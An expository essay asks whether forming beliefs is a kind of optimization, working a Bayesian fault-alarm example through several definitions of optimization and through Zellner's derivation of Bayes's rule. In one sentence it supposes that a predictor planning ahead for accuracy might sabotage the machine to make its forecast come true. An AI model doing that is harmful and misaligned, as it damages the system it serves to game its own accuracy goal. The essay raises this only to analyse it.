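# Is Forming Beliefs a Kind of Optimization, or Does It Come Before Optimization?

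## The question and its basic terms

Epistemics is the forming and revising of beliefs, as distinct from choosing actions. Optimization is any process that raises or lowers some quantity, called its objective. A shopkeeper who adjusts prices to increase profit is optimizing, as is a route planner that searches for the shortest drive. How the two relate is an open question in philosophy, statistics and computer science. On one view, forming beliefs is itself optimization, with accuracy as the objective. On another, optimization requires some beliefs first, because picking the best action depends on beliefs about what each action would lead to. A related dispute is whether intentional choice is optimization, though it looks like a clear case.

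A common starting point is Eliezer Yudkowsky's distinction, in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* (2009), between epistemic rationality, which is systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs, and instrumental rationality, which is systematically achieving one's values. Probability theory supplies the standard for beliefs. For example, whatever a person wants, it is a mistake to think "Bill plays jazz" less probable than "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz", because every jazz-playing accountant plays jazz. Decision theory supplies the standard for actions. Since Yudkowsky defines epistemic rationality as improving accuracy, a person can accept the distinction and still hold that forming beliefs is a kind of optimization, even though the distinction seems to put all the optimizing on the side of action.

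### The exchange of August 2020

The question's present wording comes from a comment thread on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Kaj_Sotala (2020), in *nostalgebraist: Recursive Goodhart's Law*, had linked to an essay by the blogger nostalgebraist on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize for it. In the essay, nostalgebraist noted that it is hard to explain why this is bad. The explanation has to show that the results get worse, which requires a standard for judging them, and any such standard has Goodhart problems of its own. One can show, for example, that Alice's cautious rule of thumb earns more money than Bob's calculated optimum, but only by accepting that there is a single function whose maximum is the true target.

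Abram Demski, who researches the theory of idealized agents, liked the essay and added that many broadly intelligent processes are not well understood as optimizing some function. A commenter named Dagon asked for examples and listed things that did seem to be optimizers: feedback mechanisms, evolution, the decision theories debated on LessWrong, and agents who satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (consistency conditions on preferences, which guarantee that an agent's choices maximize the expected value of some utility function). Dagon granted that humans do not satisfy those axioms over time, but believed that each momentary decision is an optimization calculation in the brain.

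Demski answered with logic, Bayesian updating and radical probabilism, the view that beliefs can change rationally without any piece of evidence becoming certain. He wrote that one can "sort of" think of Bayesian updates as optimization, but that they are really about "proportional response", and that radical probabilism is even further from optimizing anything. From these examples together, he concluded only that it was worth considering that epistemics isn't about optimization. He gave no argument for logic, but a simple one is that a conclusion either follows from its premises or doesn't, so there is no quantity to increase. That argument applies to whether a conclusion follows, but not to the activity of looking for a proof, which is a kind of search.

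He then applied the idea to cases that look most like optimization. Engineers train a machine-learning model by adjusting it to lower a numerical error, but they want a model that generalizes to new cases, and the error is only a proxy for that. Some of their techniques, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, soften the optimization without adding anything to the function that the training lowers. Demski thought evolution, too, is more remarkable for its ability to generalize than for how well it achieves any measurable objective. Decision theories do pick the highest-scoring action at the end, but he doubted that this last step is enough to make the whole procedure optimization. These cases seem weaker than the Bayesian one, because a training run that lowers a proxy objective is still optimizing something, even if the engineers hoped for something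 else.

Another commenter, Gordon Seidoh Worley, had an explanation of why logic and Bayesian updating resist the label. Optimization, for Worley, makes the world more likely to be one way than another, whereas logic and updating operate on the map (a representation) and leave the territory (the world) alone. Demski objected that just about anything makes the world more likely to be one way than another. Worley then proposed that there is optimization wherever there is a feedback loop, and Demski produced awkward cases on both sides of that line:

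- Snow makes a planet more reflective, which cools it, which brings more snow. This is a feedback loop, and it is not obvious that anything is being optimized.
- Guess-and-check search is optimization in the broad sense, but one lucky guess does nothing to help the next, so it fits the feedback model badly.
- An agent with a hardwired policy might steer toward a distant goal that it never measures.

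Worley was happy to count all of these as optimization, which keeps the definition but makes it very wide. The point about maps has a separate problem, since a map is also part of the world, and revising a belief changes the state of somebody's brain.

By this stage Dagon had given up most of the original position, conceding that not everything is an optimization process and that even the claim about decisions was too strong. Dagon still held that "intentionality is an optimization process". Demski suggested breaking "optimization" into more careful concepts, beginning with the distinction between selection and control from his own *Selection vs Control* (2019). Selection tries out explicit options, scores them and keeps the best, while control steers along a single path toward a target. In a separate comment Dagon agreed with Demski that epistemics isn't about optimization and added: "Epistemics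 may be pre-optimization, or may not." Nobody in the thread discussed that sentence. Their agreement leaves the question open, because something can fail to be optimization without coming before it.

The word "intentionality" in Dagon's other phrase has two meanings. In philosophy, it means being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a belief that spring is coming, which is about spring coming. In everyday English, it means being done on purpose. Dagon almost certainly meant the everyday sense, having adopted the word when backing away from a claim about decisions. The philosophical sense would also conflict with Dagon's earlier agreement that epistemics isn't optimization, because beliefs are about things, so if all aboutness were optimization, epistemics would be too.

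### A belief update, worked through

Demski's "proportional response" is easiest to see with numbers. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Suppose an operator has a credence of 0.4 that a machine is faulty, and so 0.6 that it is sound. An alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if the machine is faulty and 0.3 if it is not. The operator runs the test and the alarm sounds. Bayes's rule makes the new credence in each hypothesis proportional to the old credence times the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis:

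- Faulty: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36
- Not faulty: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

The products add up to 0.54, the probability of the alarm before the test. Dividing each product by 0.54 gives a credence of 2/3 that the machine is faulty and 1/3 that it is not. A faulty machine is three times as likely to set off the alarm as one that is not faulty (0.9 against 0.3), so the odds of a fault have tripled from 2:3 to 2:1. If the alarm had stayed silent, the products would have been 0.04 and 0.42, and the credence in a fault would have dropped to about 0.09.

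Suppose a second operator adopts the most probable hypothesis with certainty, and so is certain after the alarm that the machine is faulty. Given the alarm, "faulty" is the best guess, because it is right two times in three. The operator is also maximizing in a plain sense, by scoring the hypotheses and keeping the top one.

Suppose the alarm stays silent on a second test, and that, for a machine in a given condition, the result of one test does not affect the next. The first operator multiplies again (2/3 × 0.1 against 1/3 × 0.7) and ends with a credence of 2/9, or about 0.22, in a fault. The second operator's credences cannot change, because "not faulty" has a credence of zero, and zero times any probability is zero. This operator could avoid the problem by keeping a running tally of how well each hypothesis has done, but that would just be using Bayes's rule and then picking a winner.

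Under Bayes's rule, then, each hypothesis gains or loses credence according to how well it predicted the evidence, and the rule does not select the top-scoring one. This is the disanalogy Demski had in mind. It is real, but the rule might still maximize something, because the whole assignment of credences in the example, 2/3 and 1/3, might be the best-scoring option by some other measure.

Choosing an action brings in expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by credence. Say that stopping the machine for repairs costs 10, running a faulty machine costs 100, and running a sound one costs nothing. Before any test, running it has an expected cost of 0.4 × 100 = 40, so the operator should stop it. After an alarm, the expected cost of running it rises to about 67, so stopping is still better. After a silent test, it is a little under 9, so the operator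 should let it run. An operator who had settled on the most likely hypothesis before testing would have assumed the machine was sound and run it, ignoring the 0.4 credence in a fault that made stopping the better choice.

The choice of action also depends on the credence, but not the other way round. If the cost of stopping rises from 10 to 80, the better choice after an alarm is to keep the machine running, since the expected cost of running is 67. The credence in a fault is still 2/3, because costs enter the calculation only when the operator compares actions. The two steps are easy to separate here partly because the operator's decision doesn't affect whether there is a fault. They are harder to separate when people form beliefs about what they themselves will do.

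### What "comes before" could mean

The claim that epistemics comes before optimization could mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

Belief could come before optimization in the sense of being an input to it. The operator needs a credence to compute an expected cost, so within that decision the belief comes before the choice. *Separating Prediction from Goal-Seeking*, a forum post of March 2026, describes people as using a world model (an internal representation that predicts how the environment behaves and responds to actions) to imagine where different actions would lead, then choosing based on those predictions. Its main argument is that preferences should not influence the predictions. Someone who can't bear to imagine a bad outcome may rate it as improbable and then be unprepared when it happens. The support for this is mostly informal observation,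 as the post acknowledges. If wishes can influence predictions, minds follow the order of belief first and choice second to varying degrees, so that order may be good advice without describing how every mind works.

Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) further challenges the idea of a fixed order between forming beliefs and optimizing. Ngo proposes that a goal is a kind of world model that represents how one wants the world to be. He borrows from predictive processing, a family of theories in which beliefs mainly predict observations and goals mainly "predict" actions. He also suggests that people keep adjusting their lives to preserve a particular self-image and look away from evidence against it. In those cases, a goal determines which beliefs they form. This is a proposed way of thinking, not yet a result, and Ngo calls the idea inchoate and says he doesn't know what a world model is.

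The most direct evidence about inputs comes from theorems about agents and from formal models that try to combine belief and choice in a single calculation. The theorems can establish whether an agent that chooses well must have something like credences. Measurements of people and trained models also matter, because they can show how much preferences influence predictions in practice.

The input to an optimization may itself be the product of optimization. For example, a route planner may rely on a map that somebody else made by minimizing surveying errors. The map comes before the route, but both are products of optimization. So "epistemics is optimization" and "epistemics comes before optimization" can both be true, provided that the second is about optimizing actions. Definitions of optimization, and derivations that recover Bayes's rule by minimizing some quantity, bear on the first claim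 but don't settle which comes first.

"Comes before" could also be a historical claim, that creatures formed beliefs before they could choose among options, either in the course of evolution or while growing up. The historical order could easily be the reverse. Many philosophers hold that a part of the mind gets its function from what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it to do. One area of the brain, for example, has the function of processing information about motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories that use such functions to explain what mental states are about. If natural selection counts as optimization, then optimization was happening long before there were any believers, even though each believer's choices now take beliefs as inputs. Demski's remark about evolution complicates this, because a process that is partly a kind of learning is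 hard to classify as either belief formation or optimization. Evidence about which ability appeared first comes from biology, studies of development, and records of what a machine-learning model acquires at each stage of its training, not from theorems about ideal agents.

The claim could instead be about justification. Suppose the operator is leaving the job tomorrow and doesn't care whether the machine is faulty, or whether any belief about it is accurate. The alarm sounds, and the operator's credence in a fault stays at 0.4. If that is a mistake, then some norms of belief don't depend on anyone's goals, and in this sense they come before optimization. Yudkowsky's essay leans toward the opposite view. He writes that he is interested in Bayesian updating because he expects it to bring beliefs systematically closer to the truth, which makes the rule a means to an end. That explains why he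 values the rule, but it leaves open whether someone who doesn't care about accuracy would be wrong to ignore the alarm.

The question is about how people ought to form beliefs, so measuring how they do form them can't settle it. Thought experiments can help, particularly cases where a person could gain accuracy overall by believing something against the evidence. If the person still ought to follow the evidence, then the goal of accuracy cannot fully explain what people ought to believe. There are also theorems showing that, under certain conditions, Bayesian credences score best for accuracy. Both sides can accept these theorems, because one can say that the goal of accuracy explains the Bayesian rule and the other can say the reverse.

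## Does a belief update meet the definitions of optimization?

If optimization is any process that raises or lowers some quantity, the operator's update on the alarm qualifies, because it raises the credence in a fault from 0.4 to 2/3. A leak in a bucket also qualifies, because it lowers the water level. Several writers have proposed narrower definitions, and we can apply five of them to four cases: a single Bayesian update, a long run of updates, checking a proof, and searching for a proof. Suppose the proof has 20 lines and the rules allow ten moves at each line.

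### Hitting a small target

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) defines optimization by how small a target a process hits. The measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way to measure the size of a set of outcomes, such as counting them. It then gives a number of bits:

optimization power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one)

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), achieving the second-best of eight outcomes takes 2 bits of optimization, because two of the eight are at least that good.

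In the proof cases, finding a proof takes many more bits than checking one. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 moves, so if only one proves the theorem, finding it takes about 66 bits. Someone checking a proof has two possible verdicts, so reaching the correct one takes 1 bit, however long the proof is.

A belief update is harder to score, because it isn't obvious how to rank credences. One option is to rank them by closeness to the truth (1 if the machine is faulty, 0 if it is sound) and to count the 101 credences from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. If the machine is faulty, the alarm raises the operator's score from 0.7 bits to 1.6. If the machine is sound, the false alarm lowers the score from 1.3 bits to 0.6. The measure also rewards overconfidence. An operator who becomes certain of a fault after the alarm scores 6.7 bits when right and 0 when wrong, which averages 4.4 bits given the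 2/3 chance of a fault. An operator who follows Bayes's rule averages 1.2. So if updating is an attempt to hit a small target around the truth, Bayes's rule is a poor method, although other ways of scoring accuracy don't reward overconfidence.

One could instead rank credences by how close they are to what Bayes's rule prescribes. Every correct update would then reach the best outcome, but only because the ranking came from the rule. *Defining optimization* describes the general problem that one could claim any system was optimizing for exactly what it did. Yudkowsky guards against this by requiring that a description in terms of optimization predict something that a simpler description doesn't. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads predicts nothing more. By that standard, a single update isn't optimization, since Bayes's rule is enough to predict the result exactly.

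A long run of updates is a better candidate for optimization than a single update. Yudkowsky thinks it is useful to describe a process as optimization when an observer can't predict its steps in detail but can predict a narrow final outcome. Someone who knows that the machine is faulty can't predict each alarm, but can predict that the operator will end up nearly certain of a fault.

The choice of baseline is another difficulty. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) questions what counts as a "random try", which matters here because nobody picks credences at random. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* allows the baseline to be whatever would happen by default. With that baseline, if the operator's credence would otherwise have stayed at 0.4, any improvement scores infinitely many bits and any deterioration scores zero.

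A belief update may still count as optimization even though it follows a fixed procedure. The comments under *Measuring Optimization Power* mention a program that plays provably correct checkers, which might suggest that playing checkers takes no optimization. One commenter found this absurd, because it would mean that a problem stops being an optimization problem as soon as somebody knows how to solve it.

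### Running a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal process instead of its results. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no such search, although the person who designed it was one. Similarly, a training process searches for settings that let a neural network classify images with few errors, but the trained network generally isn't an optimizer.

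By this definition, a Bayesian update isn't optimization. The operator multiplies, adds and divides without considering any alternative credences, and repeating the update a hundred times doesn't introduce a search. Checking a proof isn't a search either, because the checker only compares each line with the rules. Searching for a proof does count as optimization, and its objective can be as simple as a score of 1 for any sequence of lines that the checker accepts and 0 for the rest.

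A credence can be an optimum even if no optimizer produced it. Suppose one program computes 0.36 ÷ 0.54. Another tries every credence c from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, calculates the penalty 0.36(1 − c)² + 0.18c² for each, and keeps the credence with the lowest penalty. Both print 0.667, but only the second runs an optimizer. So when mathematicians derive Bayes's rule by minimizing some quantity, they show that the operator's new credence is an optimum, but not that the operator optimized anything to get it.

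Hubinger and colleagues use "behavioral objective" to mean what a system appears to be optimizing, judging by its behaviour. They think everything arguably has one, including bricks. A brick's objective might just be to do whatever it does, which explains nothing. A penalty that is lowest at the Bayesian answer is more informative, since it may explain why the rule is a good one, but it still doesn't describe the operator's calculation.

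Optimization may not require search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. A LessWrong commenter gave the example of a program that differentiates a function with a single valley and solves for the point where the slope is zero. The program finds the minimum without trying any candidates, and it would be odd to deny that it is optimizing.

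Perhaps Bayes's rule is a similar shortcut to a minimum. But the program takes the function as an input, so a user can find a different minimum by supplying a different function. The operator's arithmetic takes only credences and the probabilities of the evidence, with no input for a different objective.

### Selection and control

Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* partly because the definition from Hubinger and colleagues covers selection but not control. His standard example of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly tries a candidate and gets feedback on how good it is. Trying one candidate doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final output matters. His standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It flies a single path, and each turn affects which turns are available later.

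There is a good case for calling a Bayesian update selection. Demski counts natural selection as selection, and a simple model of natural selection uses the same arithmetic as the alarm example. Suppose that 40% of a population is type A and 60% is type B, and that type A individuals leave 0.9 offspring on average while type B individuals leave 0.3. Type A's share of the next generation is 0.36 ÷ 0.54, or 2/3. In *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), Demski describes Bayesian updates as "intended to make high-quality hypotheses rise to the top." He also treats a simple filter, which accepts some items and rejects others, as a weak form of selection. An update on evidence that rules out a hypothesis is a filter of that kind.

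A single update seems to be only partly selection, because the comparison depends on what the options are. If they are hypotheses, the operator scores every one, and after many updates nearly all the credence is on one of them. But an update produces a whole assignment of credences, such as 2/3 and 1/3, rather than a winning hypothesis, and the operator never compares one assignment with another.

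Updating has less in common with control. The alarm resembles a sensor, and the operator's credences follow a single path, but the credences don't affect the machine. An operator who also chooses which tests to run influences what evidence comes next, but that choice is an action, and the update afterwards uses the same arithmetic.

A search for a proof is clearly selection, and a clever search also involves control. As *Selection vs Control* explains, a good search algorithm has to decide which option to evaluate next, and it can't get back the processing time it spends on a bad one. Checking a proof that someone else supplied involves neither selection nor control.

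### Returning to a target after a disturbance

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way. This definition doesn't require a search, a ranking or even a part of the system that does the optimizing.

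Flint's main example is a program that computes the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate x and repeatedly changes it to reduce (x² − 2)². With the step size in Flint's code, one step changes an estimate of 1 to 1.004 and an estimate of 2 to 1.984. If somebody overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program still arrives at 1.41421. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also counts as optimization, because it still ends up there if somebody changes its position or velocity along the way. Billiard balls don't count, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't count either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it.

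A single update fails this test. If somebody changes the 0.36 to 0.1 partway through the calculation, the operator gets 0.1 ÷ 0.28, or about 0.36, and nothing corrects the mistake. Flint likewise excludes a neural network that identifies faces in one pass from input to output. A proof checker who misjudges a line won't correct the mistake either, unless they check again. Proof search passes, because somebody searching for a proof can lose their current attempt and still find one later.

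A long run of updates seems to pass as well. Take one operator who starts with a credence of 0.1 in a fault and another who starts with 0.9. Each alarm triples the odds of a fault, as long as the tests are independent given the machine's condition, so eight alarms multiply them by 3⁸, or 6,561:

- Starting at 0.1, the odds go from 1:9 to 729:1, which is a credence of about 0.9986.
- Starting at 0.9, the odds go from 9:1 to 59,049:1, which is a credence of about 0.99998.

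Two people who disagreed sharply now almost agree. Overwriting a credence partway through would also make little difference in the long run, unless the new credence is exactly 0 or 1. Those two values lie outside the basin because no evidence can change them.

The operators don't converge the way the square-root program does, though. The program raises its estimate when it is too low and lowers it when it is too high, whereas an alarm triples an operator's odds even if the credence was already too high. The more confident operator's odds were 81 times the other's at the start and are still 81 times as high after eight alarms. Their disagreement matters less only because both credences are now close to 1. And an overwritten credence stays wrong if the tests stop, while the program can recover from an overwritten estimate without new information.

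The target also depends on the machine. A sound machine would typically produce three alarms and seven silences in ten tests, and each silence divides the odds by seven. An operator whose credence in a fault started at 0.9 would end at about 0.0003. So the small target set has to be something like "credence close to the truth" rather than "nearly certain of a fault", and the system has to include the machine. Including it is in the spirit of *The ground of optimization*, since Flint always analyses whole systems.

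The operator's credence tracks the machine's condition but doesn't steer it. Suppose somebody repairs the machine after eight alarms, which have raised an operator's credence that it is faulty from 0.4 to 0.9998. Ten typical tests of the repaired machine bring that down to about 0.13, even though the operator's calculation assumes that the machine's condition never changes. Nothing pushes the machine back toward being faulty. A thermostat, by contrast, steers the room's temperature. When somebody opens a window, it turns on the heating and brings the room back to the set temperature. A guided missile both tracks and steers. It can use a simple world model to track its target's location, as Demski describes, and its steering brings it to the target.

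So the convergence is tracking. It still meets Flint's definition, which doesn't distinguish between the two, and Flint deliberately leaves open whether optimization requires intentions. A belief system even does well on what Flint calls retargetability, which means that a tiny change can redirect the system. Flint contrasts robots, which can be redirected by a small change to their memory, with balls in valleys, which generally can't be redirected by a small change. If somebody swaps the operator's 0.9 and 0.3, so that alarms count as evidence of a sound machine, tests of a faulty machine will make the operator more and more certain that it is sound. But it would be strange to conclude that the operator now has a new goal, since the operator is only mistaken about what alarms mean.

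### Feedback loops

In the August 2020 thread, Worley proposed that there is optimization wherever there is a feedback loop. Demski asked whether this meant only negative feedback, which counteracts changes, or positive feedback too. If only negative feedback counts, all optimization would mean keeping something steady, as a thermostat does, and goals where more is always better would be hard to include. Allowing positive feedback would make Demski's snowy planet count as optimization.

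A single update has no feedback loop, and neither does checking a proof. In a long series of updates, each new credence becomes the starting point for the next update, but the alarms don't depend on what the operator believes, so it is doubtful that this is feedback. Searching for a proof has a loop if the searcher uses failed attempts to decide where to look next, but not if each attempt is an independent guess, as in Demski's guess-and-check case. It seems wrong that only the cleverer search should count as optimization.

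The operator's situation resembles Demski's case of an agent that steers toward a distant goal it never measures. The operator hears alarms but may never find out whether the machine is faulty, and so never measures the accuracy of any credence, though accuracy tends to improve anyway. Worley was willing to call the distant-goal agent an optimizer, so the lack of a loop between accuracy and the operator's credence can't be what excludes updating. To exclude it, Worley would need to rely on the earlier point that updating changes only the map.

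| Definition | One update | Long run of updates | Checking a proof | Searching for a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a small target | Depends on how one ranks credences | Plausibly | 1 bit at most | Yes, about 66 bits |
| Internal search with a represented objective | No | No | No | Yes |
| Selection | In part: scores hypotheses, not assignments of credence | In part, with nearly all credence on one hypothesis | No | Yes |
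| Control | No | No, unless the operator also chooses tests | No | In part, when deciding what to try next |
| Small target set from a wide basin | No | Yes, by tracking | No | Yes |
| Feedback loop | No | Doubtful | No | Only if failures guide later attempts |

Demski's example of logic therefore covers two activities, only one of which counts as optimization. His example of Bayesian updating holds up fairly well for a single update. It holds up less well for a long series of updates, where the answer depends on whether tracking is enough to count as optimization.

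### Does a predictor try to be accurate?

A similar disagreement came up in the comments on *The Credit Assignment Problem*, in which Demski discusses agents that have separate parts for forming beliefs and choosing actions. He imagined such an agent looking at the world and asking how to maximize utility, then looking at its beliefs and asking "how can I maximize accuracy?" That would make it two agents with different goals.

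A commenter objected that this question makes the process sound too much like an agent, and suggested the drier "what is accurate?" An ordinary sequence predictor, which takes a series of observations and predicts the next one, follows a fixed procedure that happens to increase accuracy. It doesn't search through possible ways of forming beliefs for the most accurate one. Demski agreed that he had over-dramatized. He still thought the belief-forming part was "optimizing" in a broad sense, because it follows a gradient toward predictive accuracy, making small changes in whichever direction improves its predictions. But it is myopic, meaning that it doesn't plan ahead to become more accurate. An operator who did plan ahead for accuracy might sabotage the machine and then be correctly certain that it was faulty.

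The objection seems right about the prediction itself, but "happens to" makes the procedure's accuracy sound too accidental. People use Bayes's rule partly because it tends to make beliefs more accurate, and engineers train predictors by searching for settings that lower their errors. A predictor can be a product of optimization, like the bottle cap, without optimizing anything when it makes a prediction. If it keeps adjusting its settings after each observation, Demski's description fits that learning process better than the commenter's does.

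*The Credit Assignment Problem* also suggests why learning to predict can work without planning. Demski claims, in what he calls an intuitive and conjectural argument, that a predictor gets its direction of improvement "for free", because whatever happens shows how each prediction should have been different. After an alarm, the operator can score both hypotheses, including the one that seemed less likely. Actions don't come with that kind of feedback, since an operator who stops the machine for repairs doesn't see what would have happened if it had kept running.

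The commenter did wonder about a reasoner that searches through steps of reasoning as an agent searches through plans, and thought that people already do this with hard abstract problems. Someone solving an integral, for example, tries one manipulation after another and abandons those that don't help. The commenter thought people handle everyday tasks, such as moving around a room, with specialized processes that don't search. Demski's intuition was that highly capable agents would need to be able to search in this way. That would make much difficult thinking optimization under any definition above that counts proof search. But the search only finds a route to the answer, and the reasoner still has to check that each manipulation is valid.

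## Mathematical derivations of Bayes's rule as a minimum

The squared penalty in the last section is lowest at the Bayesian credence of 2/3, and so are many other quantities. The best-known derivation of Bayes's rule as a minimum uses relative entropy. If that derivation is sound, Demski's contrast between "proportional response" and maximizing may be less sharp than it looks, because one rule could fit both descriptions.

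### Relative entropy

Relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a new distribution q and an old distribution p over the same hypotheses, the formula is

D(q‖p) = the sum, over all hypotheses, of q × ln(q ÷ p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. When the alarm moves the operator's credence in a fault from 0.4 to 2/3, the relative entropy is

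2/3 × ln(0.667 ÷ 0.4) + 1/3 × ln(0.333 ÷ 0.6) = 0.341 − 0.196 = 0.145

Jumping from 0.4 to certainty of a fault is a much bigger departure, at ln(1 ÷ 0.4) = 0.916. Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can change when the direction is reversed. Moving back from 2/3 to 0.4 gives 0.148. It can also be infinite. If the operator is certain of a fault, any move to a lower credence has infinite relative entropy, because the formula divides by the operator's zero credence in "not faulty". This fits Bayes's rule, which implies that no evidence can undo certainty.

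### Zellner's derivation

Arnold Zellner (1988), in *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem*, derived Bayes's rule by minimizing a quantity built from these ingredients. The mathematics is older. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, trace it to two works of 1975, one by Csiszár and one by Donsker and Varadhan. Apart from a constant, the quantity is

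cost of q = average of −ln(probability of the evidence under each hypothesis), weighted by q + D(q‖prior)

The prior is the distribution of credences before the evidence, and the posterior is the distribution after it. The first term is high if q gives a lot of credence to hypotheses that predicted the evidence badly. An alarm costs "faulty" −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and costs "not faulty" −ln 0.3 = 1.204. The second term is high if q is far from the prior. After an alarm, the costs of some possible credences are as follows (each figure is rounded separately):

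| New credence in a fault | Misfit with the evidence | Relative entropy from the prior | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (no change) | 0.765 | 0 | 0.765 |
| 0.5 | 0.655 | 0.020 | 0.675 |
| 2/3 (Bayes's rule) | 0.472 | 0.145 | 0.616 |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 0.335 | 0.660 |
| 1 (certainty) | 0.105 | 0.916 | 1.022 |

Bayes's rule has the lowest cost in the table, and a short proof shows that it has the lowest cost of all. Putting the logarithms together, the total cost is the sum of q × ln(q ÷ (prior × likelihood)), where the likelihood is the probability of the evidence under the hypothesis. The products of prior and likelihood are 0.36 and 0.18, which add up to 0.54. Dividing them by 0.54 turns them into the posterior and changes the total only by a constant:

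cost of q = D(q‖posterior) − ln 0.54 = D(q‖posterior) + 0.616

Since relative entropy is zero only when the two distributions match, the cost is lowest when q is the posterior. The same steps work for any number of hypotheses.

Walker (2006), in *Bayesian inference via a minimization rule*, describes the posterior as the result of combining relative entropy, which the prior minimizes, with misfit to the data, which is lowest when all the credence is on the hypothesis that fits best. If the operator minimized only the misfit, a single alarm would make them certain of a fault. The relative entropy term makes the response proportional.

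Zellner explained the criterion differently, treating inference as a process that takes in information (the prior and the likelihood) and produces information (the posterior and the overall probability of the data). He measured each with an average logarithm, subtracted the input from the output and looked for the rule that minimized the difference. In the machine example, this difference is the total cost minus 0.616, so it is 0.148 for an operator who doesn't change their mind, 0.405 for one who becomes certain, and 0 under Bayes's rule. Zellner called Bayes's rule 100% efficient because it neither loses nor adds information.

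### The published discussion

*The American Statistician* printed Zellner's paper with four comments, the most enthusiastic by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. He had long taught that the main justification for Bayes's rule was logical consistency, but a prominent critic of Bayesian methods had told him that consistency gives no reason to expect sensible conclusions. Jaynes thought more people might accept Zellner's starting point, that a method of inference should neither ignore information nor add false information. He also expected others to find further senses in which Bayes's rule is optimal.

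Bruce Hill questioned whether people should always want to conserve information in this sense. A statistician who looks at the data may realize that the original model was poor, and Hill thought the statistician should then be free to revise both the model and the prior. But he agreed with Zellner that anyone who departs from the principle should say where the departure comes from.

José Bernardo objected to the criterion itself. He accepted that the logarithm of a probability measures information, but not that the logarithm of a likelihood does, and he asked what the likelihood was supposed to give information about. He pointed out that one can also derive Bayes's rule by treating a stated belief as a decision and scoring it for accuracy. Zellner replied that his likelihood term measures how spread out the likelihood is, and that his result was "fundamentally different" from Bernardo's because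 it involves no utilities. So Zellner, the person best known for deriving Bayes's rule by minimization, didn't take his result to show that forming beliefs is a way of pursuing utility.

Solomon Kullback, after whom the divergence is partly named, thought most of the derivation was unnecessary. He rewrote Zellner's criterion as the relative entropy of q from the Bayesian posterior, as in the proof above, which made the result immediate. Zellner kept his longer proof because it could be adapted to other problems, such as those where the prior and the data deserve different weights.

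### Is the result trivial?

One objection to Kullback's shortcut, which he didn't raise, is that any distribution minimizes its distance from itself. If the operator settled on a credence of 0.9 out of superstition, that credence would minimize the relative entropy from (0.9, 0.1), but that wouldn't make it any more justified.

Knoblauch and colleagues consider this objection and agree that infinitely many optimization problems have the posterior as their solution, and that most of these are tautological because stating them requires already knowing the posterior. But Zellner's objective can be written down using only the prior and the likelihood.

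This reply seems right, but it is a reply about how one states the objective. The proof shows that Zellner's cost and the tautological one differ by a constant, so they rank every possible credence in the same order. What the independent statement adds is a set of parts that one can change, and changing them produces rules other than Bayes's:

- **Weights.** An operator who distrusts the alarm could count the misfit term at half weight. The odds of a fault then rise by a factor of √3 instead of 3, and the credence after an alarm is 0.54.
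- **Losses.** Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replace the misfit term with any loss the user chooses, which makes each new credence proportional to the old one times e^(−loss). Someone who only wants to know the median of a population can use the distance between a proposed median and each observation, and doesn't need a model of the whole population. An operator who had no idea how often alarms sound could set a loss of 0 for "faulty" and 1 for "not faulty" after an alarm, and would end with a credence of 0.64.
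- **Restrictions.** Variational inference keeps the objective but considers only distributions of some convenient form. If the operator's logbook had boxes only for 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the best available entry would be 0.75, at a cost of 0.633.

Bissiri and colleagues give a reason for using relative entropy, rather than something else, as the penalty for leaving the prior. They require that two pieces of evidence lead to the same beliefs whether a person processes them together or one after the other, and they prove that, within a broad class of divergences, only relative entropy (up to a scale factor) meets this requirement. Another penalty can fail it. For example, suppose (c − p)² ÷ (p(1 − p)) replaces D(q‖prior), where p is the old credence in a fault and c the new one. An operator who starts at 0.4 ends at 0.29 if an alarm comes before a silent test, but at 0.24 if the silent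 test comes first. Bayes's rule gives 2/9 (about 0.22) in either order.

This makes the choice of objective much less arbitrary. But the case for minimizing this particular quantity then depends on a requirement about belief, that the order of the evidence shouldn't matter. So although the derivation shows that a norm of belief can take the form of an optimization problem, it gives little support to the idea that norms of optimization are more basic than norms of belief.

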